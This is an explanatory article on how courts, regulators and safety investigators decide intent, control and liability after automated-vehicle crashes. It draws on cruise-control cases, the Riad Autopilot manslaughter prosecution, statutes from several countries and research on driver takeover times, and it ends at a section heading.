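# How courts and regulators test whether an automated vehicle's harmful action was intended or within its operator's control

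## What has to be proved after an automated vehicle causes harm

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. When one injures or kills someone, police, courts and safety agencies must establish who or what was driving, mostly using legal concepts older than the technology. Texas, for instance, still defines intent and recklessness in a code its legislature adopted in 1973.

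Most of the difficulty can be seen in one type of crash. A car speeds up on a residential street and kills a person. The driver tells the police that the car was driving itself. The manufacturer replies that the driver had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the software's commands. A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 followed this pattern, according to *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

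The dispute between the two sides contains three questions, although it appears to be about a single fact. The first is what the vehicle did, and whether a person or the software commanded it. The second is whether anybody, in the car or elsewhere, could have stopped it in the time available. The third is whether anybody meant the death, foresaw it or ought to have foreseen it.

Answering one of these questions rarely settles the others. The car's data may prove that the driver pressed the accelerator, but the data would be the same whether he mistook it for the brake, fainted with his foot on it, or meant to speed up. If the software gave the command, but the driver had four seconds to brake and was looking at his phone, the failure to prevent the death was still at least partly his.

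### Levels of automation and the meaning of "operator"

Engineers and regulators classify the technology on a six-level scale published by SAE International, a standards body. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), split the scale in two according to who performs the driving task. At level 0 the person does everything. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. The car helps with either steering or speed at level 1 and with both at level 2, but the person must supervise throughout. From level 3 upwards an automated driving system performs the whole task while it is on. Level 3 and 4 systems do this only under set conditions, and a level 3 system also needs a person who will take over when asked. A level 5 system does not need that person and is not limited to set conditions.

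A product's name is a poor guide to its level of automation. The NTSB notes that Tesla classes its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" as level 2, which leaves the driver fully responsible for the driving. So a driver who says that such a car "was driving itself" may be honest and still have no legal excuse.

The level of automation also changes what the parties argue about. Marchant and Bazzi see few new liability problems at levels 0 to 2, apart from drivers relying too much on the system. At level 3 the dispute is over whether the vehicle or the person was responsible, and at levels 4 and 5 the focus is on the vehicle. According to a 2026 law-firm advisory in the National Law Review, both the manufacturer and the driver may face liability at level 3 if the system requests a handover too late or the person does not respond, and some carmakers have retreated from level 3 for this reason.

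"Operator" is harder to define than any of the levels of automation. In a broad sense it covers whoever runs a vehicle: the person in the driver's seat, a remote worker who drives it over a data link, or a company that manages a fleet. Many driverless services also employ people who send the vehicle information or advice without steering or braking it (remote assistance), and it is debatable whether they count as operators. It is even less clear whether the software's developer does. California defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". In *Preventing a collision with the future*, Hindin (2022) suggests that this definition could include manufacturers or software designers. It might also include a passenger who taps a start button. Hindin asks for legislation to define the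 term clearly.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* instead created the "user-in-charge", a person in an authorised vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because the automated feature is on. With some exceptions, that person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. These provisions did not take effect when the Act became law. When no responsible person is in the vehicle, a licensed operator must oversee the service. Someone sitting behind the wheel while the automated feature drives is therefore the operator under California's definition, but the British scheme largely frees them from criminal liability for the driving.

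### The act and the mental element

Most serious crimes require an act done with a particular state of mind, called the mental element. The Texas *Penal Code* requires the act to be voluntary. A driver who was unconscious when his foot pressed the pedal did not act voluntarily, so a prosecutor would have to rely on an earlier choice, such as setting out when he knew he was ill. Failing to act is an offence only where the law imposes a duty to act. If the software accelerated and the person did nothing, such a duty plausibly applies to a driver supervising a level 2 system but plausibly not to a passenger in the back of a robotaxi.

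The act must also cause the death. In Texas, this means the death would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, alone or together with another cause. A contributing software fault absolves the driver only if the fault was clearly enough to cause the death by itself and the driver's conduct clearly was not.

The possible states of mind can be ranked, and one example can illustrate them all. A man is driving down a residential street with driver assistance on when the car surges forward and kills a woman crossing ahead. A camera across the road would record the same thing whatever his state of mind.

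If a driver presses the pedal in order to hit someone, he has direct intent. In the Texas wording, causing the result is his "conscious objective or desire". If he is instead fleeing another car and has no wish to harm her, but knows he is virtually certain to hit her because she fills the only gap, English lawyers call this oblique intent. Texas classes it separately as "knowing", which requires awareness that the result is reasonably certain.

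He was reckless if he was merely impatient with a cautious system, knew that people cross there, and took the risk anyway. Recklessness in Texas means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from ordinary care. If he was unaware of the risk but should have been aware of it, he was negligent. Criminal negligence also requires a gross departure from ordinary care, but a civil negligence claim requires only a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability, the least demanding standard, requires no proof of state of mind. Under the rule as Hindin states it, if a faulty sensor had registered a pedal press that never happened, the manufacturer could owe damages for a defective product even if it had taken reasonable precautions.

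In Texas, the same movement of a driver's foot can be any of three homicide offences, depending on the driver's mental state. A person who causes a death intentionally or knowingly commits murder, normally a first-degree felony. Causing a death recklessly is manslaughter, normally a second-degree felony, and causing one by criminal negligence is criminally negligent homicide, a less serious offence still.

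English judges have struggled to separate oblique intent from recklessness. One of their worst decisions came in 1960, when the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that murder was the right verdict for a driver who had driven off with a policeman clinging to his car. The court treated him as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed that in 1967, and since then murder has depended on what the accused actually had in mind. The modern authority is the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), about a father who threw his baby son onto a hard surface. The trial judge had told the jury that they could find intent if the father realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that this was too wide, replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter, and approved a test of whether the accused foresaw the harm as virtually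 certain. Lord Steyn added that "intent" need not mean precisely the same thing everywhere in criminal law.

Whether a driver was aware of a risk or only should have been is likely to matter a good deal if he was relying on software. If he sincerely believed that the car would brake for pedestrians whatever he did with the pedal, he may not have been aware of the risk. That belief could defeat a charge based on recklessness, but it might still be foolish enough to be criminally negligent.

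### What each body decides

Four kinds of body may examine the same crash, and they have different jobs.

| Body | What it decides | How strong the evidence must be |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal court | Whether this defendant committed this offence, including any mental element | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| Civil court | Whether a defendant owes compensation | More likely than not ("preponderance of the evidence" in the United States) |
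| Defect regulator | Whether a type of vehicle or part poses an unreasonable risk and needs a recall | An administrative finding, often from the record of failures |
| No-blame safety investigator | What probably caused the crash, and how to prevent another | No courtroom standard, since the investigator decides nobody's liability |

In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. Under California's comparative-negligence rules, which Hindin describes, a court can divide fault by percentage among a driver, a manufacturer and the victim.

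In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decides whether a vehicle has a safety defect, and its decision does not depend on what any particular driver was thinking. In an enforcement bulletin on automated technology, NHTSA (2016) explained that it may find a defect from a component's performance record alone, without identifying the engineering cause. It looks for a "significant number of failures", which need not be a large percentage. It compares the failure rate with that of comparable parts and considers the severity of the harm. If it knows the root cause, as it may with a software error, it can find a defect before anything has failed on the road. The agency must then determine whether the defect poses an unreasonable risk of future crashes or injuries. It also takes predictable misuse by owners into account.

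Safety investigators are even less concerned with guilt. In its rules of procedure, NTSB (2021) describes its investigations as fact-finding, with no adverse parties, and says they are not conducted to determine rights, liabilities or blame. It looks for one or more "probable causes" and has the first right of access to wreckage and witnesses it considers pertinent. The companies involved may lend technical staff to the inquiry, but not their lawyers. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the purpose of Britain's planned inspectors likewise does not include establishing blame or liability.

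These processes can run at the same time. Within a month of the Katy crash, prosecutors had charged the driver with manslaughter, and the dead woman's family had sued him and Tesla (ABC7 Chicago, *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman*, 2026). Both federal agencies had also opened inquiries by then.

### One set of facts, several answers

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the man in the residential street, the car's data show that the accelerator was fully pressed for five seconds with no braking. The man says he fainted. His doctors find nothing wrong but cannot rule out a faint. Cars of the same model have had thirty similar crashes.

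A criminal jury may well believe that the driver was awake. But if fainting remains a reasonable possibility, the jurors cannot be sure that he acted voluntarily or consciously took a risk, and they should acquit him of manslaughter. A civil jury with the same evidence need only find it more likely than not that he was awake and careless. It could award damages against him, and perhaps assign a share to the manufacturer for letting the car accelerate at full power towards a pedestrian. The defect regulator would care more about the thirty other crashes. If the crash rate is worse than that of comparable cars, the regulator might seek a recall even though the driver pressed the pedal every time. The safety investigator could name both the pedal press and the car's design as probable causes and recommend a software change.

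The same crash could lead to an acquittal, an award of damages, a recall and a safety recommendation without contradiction. So when an agency announces that a driver "overrode" the system, it has said who was in command of the vehicle, but it may have said very little about whether anyone is guilty.

Police findings and civil outcomes can also diverge in real cases. Marchant and Bazzi describe a collision in San Francisco in December 2017, in which a General Motors car in self-driving mode began to change lanes and then moved back, and a motorcyclist coming up from behind hit it. The police report put the fault on the motorcyclist alone, but he sued, and General Motors settled on terms that his lawyer described as satisfactory. A settlement is not a finding of fault, and the company may have settled only because it feared the publicity or the jury.

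### Five ways of deciding

There are five broad approaches to deciding such cases. The first is to hold whoever the law treats as the driver responsible for the driving. The second is to hold people responsible only for harm they had a real chance to prevent. The third is to look for a purpose in the vehicle's own decisions by checking whether it would have acted differently in different circumstances. The fourth, which those who doubt that a machine can have intentions in any useful sense may prefer, is to examine the company and what its managers and engineers wanted, knew or chose to ignore. The fifth is to disregard intent and either judge the vehicle's conduct or design against a fixed standard or make somebody pay whenever it causes harm.

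Much of the disagreement is about evidence. Courts and regulators that determine control by legal status often need a reliable record of whether the system was on, off, overridden or asking a person to take over. If they instead ask who had a chance to prevent the harm, they need to know who could have intervened. For an empty robotaxi, they need to know what a remote worker could see and command, and how quickly. Investigators may have to trace a bad manoeuvre back through sensors, trained software and updates to its source before they can attribute a purpose to the vehicle or an intention to the company. If they cannot, the case for a standard that does not require intent becomes stronger, but a claimant must still prove that the vehicle caused the harm.

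## The view that whoever was legally driving must answer

The first of the five approaches assigns responsibility by legal role and pays little attention to the mechanics of the crash. Whoever the law treats as the driver has certain duties, such as keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights, and must answer for any breach, no matter who or what was working the controls.

People can know a rule like this in advance. Before setting off in a car with driver assistance, a driver can find out that he will be responsible if it runs a red light. He can then decide whether to trust the system, how closely to watch it and how much insurance to buy. If his responsibility depended on what the software was computing at the moment of impact, he would not know whether he was responsible until engineers had investigated the crash.

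The rule also leaves much less to prove. On a speeding charge after a crash like the one in Katy, a court applying a status test would not have to decide whether the software or the driver's foot caused the speeding, because the person supervising a level 2 system is the driver either way. With an automated driving system, the court would also have to determine whether the system was on.

Without such a rule, nobody may answer for the harm. The driver can say he relied on the software, the manufacturer can say it told him to supervise, and both may have a fair point. A status rule gives the police and the victim somebody to approach first, and leaves that person to pursue the manufacturer if the product was at fault.

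### The cruise-control cases

American judges heard the argument that the car was driving itself long before anyone sold driver assistance under that name. In *State v. Packin* (1969), an early example from the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, radar had clocked Milton Packin at 69 miles per hour in a 50-mile zone. He testified that he had got his cruise control repaired early that morning, set it to 50 and not looked at the speedometer after that. He said the car then "took off".

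Packin argued that the device was driving and he was not, and that even if he was driving, the setting of 50 proved that he meant to obey the limit. The judges rejected both arguments. They held that a motorist who entrusts the car to an automatic device is still "driving" it and cannot avoid a legal duty by delegating the task to a machine. The offence also did not require any intention to speed. Packin had relied on *State v. Kremer*, in which the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1962 cleared a man whose brakes failed without warning at a flashing red light. The New Jersey judges thought this was a poor comparison because Kremer had no chance to correct the fault, whereas Packin "had but to touch the brake".

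In *State v. Baker* (1977), the Kansas Court of Appeals upheld Keith Baker's conviction for driving at 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. The trial judge had excluded Baker's evidence that his cruise control had stuck in the "accelerate" position, and that he had pressed the off and coast buttons and tapped the brakes without immediate success. By his account, then, Baker had tried the remedy that the New Jersey judges thought was open to Packin.

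Baker accepted that speeding in Kansas was an absolute-liability offence, for which the prosecution need not prove any state of mind. He argued that it must still prove a voluntary act, and that a car accelerating against his efforts was not one. The court had "no doubt" that a driver would have a valid defence if the speeding resulted from an unforeseen event that he did not cause and could not prevent, but it refused to treat a faulty cruise control as such an event. It reasoned that brakes and throttle are essential to operating the vehicle, and that their unexpected failure "differ[s] significantly" from the failure of a device to which the driver has voluntarily handed partial control. The judges did not explain why this difference matters so much, but presumably it is because drivers have to rely on the brakes and can choose not to use cruise control.

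Their reasoning amounts to a voluntary-delegation test, which a court could apply in four steps:

1. Decide whether the person had taken on the operation of the vehicle. A mere passenger has not.
2. Check whether the offence requires a mental element. Baker's did not. If it does, the prosecution must prove that element separately.
3. Identify what failed. If an essential part such as the brakes or throttle failed unexpectedly, the driver has a defence, provided that he did not cause the failure and could not have prevented the result.
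4. If an optional device failed, ask whether the driver switched it on. If he did, the law treats him as the agent of what the car then did. The malfunction may reduce his penalty but does not defeat the charge.

The judges did not have to decide whether a driver is liable when someone else has switched the device on, because Baker never suggested that anyone had. They also observed that he seemed able to stop when the police told him to, so he may have had more control than he claimed.

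Courts elsewhere disagreed about the third step. A Connecticut court cleared a speeding driver whose throttle spring had broken through no fault of his own. But in *Kettering v. Greene* (1966), which the Kansas judges discussed, Ohio's Supreme Court restored the conviction of a city bus driver who had failed to stop at a stop sign because his brakes gave out. He had received no warning of the defect, and maintaining the brakes was not his job.

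*Packin* and *Baker* are decisions of intermediate state courts about small penalties. Baker's penalty was $10 and costs, which the trial court suspended while he appealed. Kansas repealed the speeding section in 1996, though the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes still lists *Baker* beneath it as authority that a defective cruise control is no defence. The principle behind the case remains in Kansas Statutes' *Guilt without culpable mental state, when* (2020), under which a person can commit a traffic infraction without any guilty state of mind if the legislature clearly meant the offence to require none.

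Modern cars make it harder to distinguish an essential part from an optional device. Assistance software often works through the same electronic throttle and brakes as the driver, so one fault may belong in both categories. Automatic emergency braking is commonly on from the moment the car starts, so if it stops the car on a motorway with nothing ahead and a lorry runs into the back, it is hard to say that the driver delegated anything.

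### Driver assistance in the criminal courts

In the prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad, the view that the legal driver must answer carried a possible prison sentence, where earlier it had led to a $10 fine. Shortly after midnight on 29 December 2019, Riad, a limousine driver, was in his own Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance on. The car came off the end of a freeway in Gardena, California, at 74 miles per hour, hit a Honda Civic at a junction and killed the two people inside, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021.

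According to Krisher and Dazio (2022), Riad appears to have been the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in which a motorist was using partial automation. The car in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, was a company's test vehicle. The charging documents in Riad's case did not mention Autopilot, and a status test would not require them to.

Courthouse News' *Judge orders trial in Tesla autopilot manslaughter case* describes the preliminary hearing, where a Tesla engineer testified that Riad had engaged Autopilot about 20 minutes before the crash and had last set the speed to 75. His hands were on the wheel, so the car gave him no warning. He did not brake or steer. The prosecutor argued that a person behind the wheel must pay attention, and that doing nothing showed a reckless disregard for others. Riad's lawyer replied that driving at 74 on a city street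 was not gross negligence and that, without the crash, the police would have given his client a ticket. He also disputed the evidence that the light was red. The judge found enough evidence for a trial.

Because Riad was legally the driver, he had a duty to brake. The lawyers in his manslaughter case argued over how badly he had failed in that duty, which his legal status did not settle.

Riad pleaded no contest to both counts, which alleged gross negligence, so no jury decided the case. He had faced more than seven years in custody, but a judge gave him probation (Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023)). CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla 'Autopilot' crash which killed two motorists avoids jail* reported that the terms included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service. Because the plea produced no ruling on the law, the case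 is better evidence of what prosecutors will charge than of what appeal judges will accept.

The conviction also left Tesla's share of the blame undecided. Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023) reports that Tesla said its cars require human supervision and are not autonomous, while critics said its marketing implied the opposite. Both families sued Riad and Tesla. In December 2023, on the day a court ordered Riad to pay just over $23,000 in restitution, Tesla announced a recall of more than two million vehicles to fix the feature that checks whether drivers are paying attention. A lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family told Fortune that the recall would probably have prevented the deaths if it confined Autopilot to controlled-access highways, which may be true even though Riad was the driver.

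China's highest court has since stated the rule for driver assistance in general terms. On 13 February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published Guiding Case No. 271, on dangerous driving by a man identified only as Wang. Guiding cases are meant to give courts across the country a common standard (Caixin, *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems*, 2026). After drinking, Wang switched on his car's assistance system, used an illegally installed device to fool the system that monitors the driver, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped near his destination, blocking the road, and passers-by found him. He received a month and 15 days in detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan, about $580 (Xinhua, *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech*, 2026).

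Wei (2026) sets out the holding in *辅助驾驶,车主不能免责!最高法首发指导性案例*. Its general rule is that driver assistance cannot take the driver's place. The person who activates it is still the one actually performing the driving task and must keep the car safe. More narrowly, someone who activates assistance and uses a privately fitted accessory to evade its monitoring is liable as the driver even when he is not in the driver's seat.

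Wang's was an easy case, since he was drunk before he set off and had deliberately defeated the safeguard. The court classes drunk driving as an intentional crime, and Wang could not have intended anything while asleep, so his intent presumably lay in setting the car in motion. The general part of the holding covers far more people, including sober drivers who are watching the road. But Wang's offence was complete once he drove drunk, so the case gives little idea of how a Chinese court would treat an attentive driver whose software killed someone before he could react.

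### Statutes that name a driver

Driver assistance systems always require a person to supervise, so judges could extend the old rule that the driver is responsible. A car with an automated driving system may be empty, so legislatures have had to decide who or what legally counts as the driver.

Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2017) defined the operator as the person who caused the technology to engage, the same rule as in *Baker*. The legislature amended that section, 316.85, in 2019. Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024) now defines the operator as the engaged system, whether or not anyone is in the vehicle.

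This relieves the passenger, but it gives the role to a system that has no money and cannot go to prison. The section does not name a person to be ticketed in its place. It applies only for the purposes of the traffic chapter, and only "unless the context otherwise requires", so it does not clearly decide who is at fault in an injury claim. A separate provision requires robotaxi fleets to carry insurance, so victims at least have a fund to claim against. A lawyer's memorandum from June, *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida* (Smatko, 2026), found no reported Florida decision on an injury claim involving a fully autonomous vehicle.

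Texas used to treat the owner as the operator "solely" for assessing compliance with traffic law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) replaced that rule. Since 1 September 2025, under the Texas Transportation Code's *Vehicle Operators* (2026), an engaged automated driving system is the operator, "including" for traffic law. The change from "solely" to "including" suggests that the system may be the operator for other purposes, though the section does not list them.

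Unlike Florida's section, the Texas section specifies who receives the ticket. It goes to the vehicle's owner or, if the vehicle runs under a state authorization, to the holder of that authorization, typically a company with a driverless fleet. However, the bill's definition of an automated driving system begins at level 3, while the ticket rule covers only vehicles capable of level 4 or 5. If a level 3 car speeds with its system on, the system is the operator, and the section doesn't specify who receives the ticket. A police officer might well cite the person in the driver's seat, who could reply that by law he was not operating the car.

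Receiving a ticket does not make the owner guilty of a more serious offense. Homicide in Texas depends on a person's own conduct and state of mind, and an owner who was at home when the car ran a red light does not meet either requirement merely by owning it.

Under section 1a of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2017, anyone who activates a highly or fully automated function and uses it to control the vehicle still counts as the driver, even without steering by hand. Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic but requires them to stay alert enough to take over promptly when the system asks or when the need should be obvious. This driver has the same status as Packin but a lighter duty. Compensation depends less on who counts as the driver, because the vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries regardless of fault. Criminal liability is harder to settle, particularly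 how absorbed in a film a driver may be before a late takeover becomes criminal negligence. For vehicles with no driver, a 2021 amendment requires a "technical supervisor", who can remotely shut the vehicle down or approve a manoeuvre but is not treated as an ordinary driver.

California's new procedure largely avoids the question of who was driving. Driverless cars that broke traffic rules had "gotten away with it" until the summer of 2026, according to a Los Angeles Times report carried by the Miami Herald (2026). Since 1 July, an officer who sees an alleged violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The California Department of Motor Vehicles memo *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) adds that the officer may tell the vehicle's remote operator that a notice is coming. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond,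 according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Some newspapers called these notices citations, which is a little misleading. The department told reporters that it would investigate each notice and decide what the company must fix. If the company cannot do so, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its operating permit (The Washington Times (2026)). For a large fleet, that is a much more serious threat than a fine. But the procedure does not convict anyone or compensate an injured pedestrian, who must still bring a civil claim and show who is liable. California's older and rather vague definition of the operator could matter in that claim.

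China may soon distinguish driver assistance from automation by statute. In August 2026 its legislature considered a draft road-safety law with a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles (Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026)). Cars with only driver assistance would stay under the ordinary rules, in line with the Wang case. MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the manufacturer or importer would answer for traffic violations that occur while an automated function is on, unless it proved that the violation was unrelated to the function.

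That reversal of the burden of proof is a sensible addition, because the company holds most of the evidence. The draft is less clear about who pays compensation. In the unofficial English translation by Newly Possible, the general rules on compensation refer to "the motor vehicle party", and the chapter on automation does not specify whether this means the owner or the manufacturer. The draft leaves the procedure for handling violations to the public security ministry and the details of compulsory insurance to the State Council, China's cabinet.

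### Status without control

One objection to all these rules is that they can condemn someone who could do nothing. The Ohio bus driver is one example. Another is the driver in *State v. Miller* (Minnesota Court of Appeals, 1986), who spilled hot coffee on himself and, startled and in pain, briefly stepped on the accelerator. Radar measured his speed at 40 mph in a 30 mph zone. He argued that he had never intended to press the pedal, but the court upheld his conviction.

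Software can create harder cases than these. An assistance system might steer a car across the centre line half a second before a collision. An attentive driver with both hands on the wheel would then be in much the same position as Kremer when his brakes failed, except that this driver had switched the system on some miles earlier.

Defenders of the status test reply that pressing the button is what matters. The driver chose to use the system for his own convenience and exposed other people to the risk that it would fail. The Kansas judges quoted a similar point from the US Supreme Court's *Morissette v. United States* (1952), that someone accused of an offence of this kind, even if he did not will it, "usually is in a position to prevent it" with reasonable care. Wang's case is the most persuasive illustration, because he himself took every step that left him asleep and unable to act.

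The reply is a good one for minor penalties, but it depends on the word "usually", and that weakness matters more as the penalty rises. A decision to use cruise control can support a $10 fine but not, by itself, a prison sentence, because the decision is lawful and nearly always harmless. For manslaughter, a prosecutor has to show that the decision, or what the driver did after it, was itself culpable. The prosecutor in Riad's case objected that he did nothing when the freeway ended. She did not suggest that turning on Autopilot on a freeway was criminal.

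The Supreme People's Court made a similar distinction in Guiding Case No. 269, published the same day as Wang's. Traffic police in China may assign a driver full or main responsibility for a crash because he fled the scene. Wei reports that criminal courts must not simply adopt that finding. They must examine what caused the crash, and they cannot base criminal responsibility on flight that neither caused it nor made it worse. The defendant went free. Driving with an assistance system engaged differs from fleeing a crash, but a lawyer defending an attentive driver could reasonably ask the court to examine causes in the same way.

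The reply is also weaker the more of the driving the vehicle does. At level 3 and above, the manufacturer invites the person to stop driving, and the law often allows it. It would be strange to hold him responsible for a crash because he did so, and Britain, for example, largely frees its user-in-charge from such liability. A robotaxi passenger has chosen even less. She may have tapped "start", but under the first step of the *Baker* test she never took on the operation of the vehicle, and it is hard to imagine a court punishing her because the vehicle ran a red light.

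The company chose to put the robotaxi on the road, and it knows far more than its passengers about how the system fails. Holding the company to the driver's duties is therefore easier to defend, at least where the sanction is a fine or the loss of a permit. But even a company can have the same complaint as the bus driver. If a lorry pushes a stationary robotaxi through a red light in Texas, the section on operators has no express exception for the company that receives the ticket. The Chinese draft would let the manufacturer prove that its software played no part in the incident.

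## The view that people answer only for what they could have prevented

The Ohio bus driver and the company with the stationary robotaxi could both say that nothing they did at that moment would have changed the result. Under the second approach, this is a complete defense, because people are responsible for a harm only if they had a real chance to prevent it, whatever the law calls them.

A court can ask four questions to decide whether a person had a chance to prevent the harm. It first asks whether the person had notice, from an alert or from the road itself, that they needed to act. It then asks whether enough time remained, whether a working control such as a brake pedal or stop button was within reach, and whether the person was capable of using it. Someone who has fainted is not capable, and an untrained attendant may not be either. If all four answers are yes, the court still has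 to consider whether using the control would have avoided the harm or made it less serious.

In the earlier example, a man's car surges forward on a residential street. If it surges four seconds before it reaches the woman, and his brakes work, he has a chance to save her. If it surges half a second before, he has none, though he is legally the driver in both cases.

The usual argument for the test is fairness. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the state should punish only people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. People can then avoid punishment by choosing to obey, which a driver with half a second to react cannot do.

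The claim that punishment without control "deters nothing" goes too far, so the test has to rest mainly on fairness. Jeremy Bentham held that punishing people who could not have acted otherwise is pointless, because no threat could have changed what they did. But Hart pointed out that punishing them may still deter others, who will see that they can't escape by inventing an excuse. A strict rule might also make drivers more reluctant to switch on a poor system.

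### How much time a driver needs

Suppose a car with a level 3 system is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, towards a stationary lorry that the system cannot handle. The system issues a transition demand *T* seconds before the car would reach the lorry. The driver takes *t* seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

If *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration, the car needs *v*²/2*a*, or about 64 metres, to stop. It stops short of the lorry if *vT* is at least *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. Dividing by *v* gives *T* ≥ *t* + *v*/2*a*, so the driver must start braking at least 2.1 seconds before the car would have reached the lorry.

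| Warning | Distance to the lorry | Driver who takes 2.72 s | Driver who takes 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 150 m | Stops with 4 m to spare | Hits the lorry at full speed |
| 10 s | 300 m | Stops with 154 m to spare | Stops with 56 m to spare |

Takeover time runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. An earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases had found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distribution also has a long tail of slow drivers, so a warning that suits the average driver is too short for many others. The 5-second row shows how little margin even the average driver may have.

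Takeover time also depends on how much warning the driver gets. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites meta-analyses in which each extra second of warning lengthens the response by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. A driver with ten seconds of warning instead of five might take 1 to 1.5 seconds longer to respond, but would still have 3.5 to 4 more seconds left to act. Tasks that occupy the eyes slow the response, while listening seems not to.

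Researchers disagree on how much warning is enough, partly because they measure different things. Among the studies that *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* compares, one found that drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Another found that drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. Liang and colleagues report suggestions of 5 to 15 seconds and caution that drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

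A driver who has taken the wheel may not yet know what is on the road. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) put 30 Volvo employees on a public road in Gothenburg in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a colleague drove it from the back seat using hidden controls. After a take-over request, participants had six seconds to press two buttons on the steering wheel. One second after the request, only 8% of them were looking at the road, largely because the request drew their eyes to the instrument display. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to its normal level for manual driving.

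These were routine handovers near the end of a permitted stretch of road, and drivers might look up sooner in an emergency. But a court that measures only how long a driver took to put his hands on the wheel is likely to overstate his chance of preventing the harm.

The best-known figure in this area is ten seconds, from the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. If the driver does not respond to a transition demand, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally a controlled stop, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. Until then the system must keep driving, and it must brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. The regulation does not guarantee the driver ten seconds' warning before every danger.

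How much warning the driver gets depends on the event. Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the takeover demand early enough to stop by itself if nobody takes over. At 30 metres per second, it travels 300 metres during the ten-second wait and another 112 metres while braking at the regulation's normal limit of 4 m/s². For an unplanned event, such as a load falling off a lorry, the car issues the demand when it detects the load, however close the load is. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping at once. An investigator therefore has to establish from the crash whether a particular driver had ten seconds.

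Driver assistance can give much less warning. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars warned their drivers 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane, or about 15 metres of travel at 30 metres per second. A driver who waits for such an alert has practically no chance of responding in time. But a person supervising a level 2 system is supposed to be watching the road and may notice the drift before the car reacts. Whether a driver had notice can therefore depend on whether he was entitled to look away.

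### What controllability classes can prove

Before a car goes on sale, its maker estimates how many drivers could cope if a part failed. ISO 26262, the main international standard on the safety of vehicle electronics, sorts hazards into four classes of controllability.

| Class | Meaning | Share of drivers or other road users able to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No threshold; typically a mere distraction, such as the radio getting louder |
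| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Engineers combine the controllability class with the severity of the possible injury and how often the situation arises, and the result determines how rigorous the safety work on that part must be. A population figure suits that purpose, but in court it does not by itself show that a particular driver who failed to control a C1 fault was at fault, even if 99 people in 100 would have managed.

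Classing a fault as "simply controllable" does not show that a driver who crashed could probably have prevented it. Suppose that 10,000 drivers meet a fault that exactly 99% of drivers can control. The 100 who cannot control it crash. Suppose also that 1% of the other 9,900 crash because they are looking at their phones, which adds 99 crashes. About half of the drivers who crashed could not have prevented it. The 99% figure does not apply to the drivers a court sees, because it covers everyone who met the fault and not only those who crashed.

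The standard also assumes a driver who is fit to drive, properly trained and obeying the law, so its classes are little help in judging what somebody who was tired or watching a film could have done. The evidence for a class can also be weak. If 20 test drivers all control a fault, this shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 85% of drivers could, since 0.85 to the power of 20 is about 0.04. At the other end of the scale, a C3 rating does not show that a particular driver was unable to control the fault, because as many as 89% of drivers might have done so. The class is better evidence of what the manufacturer expected from its customers than of what one customer could do.

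### The Tempe crash

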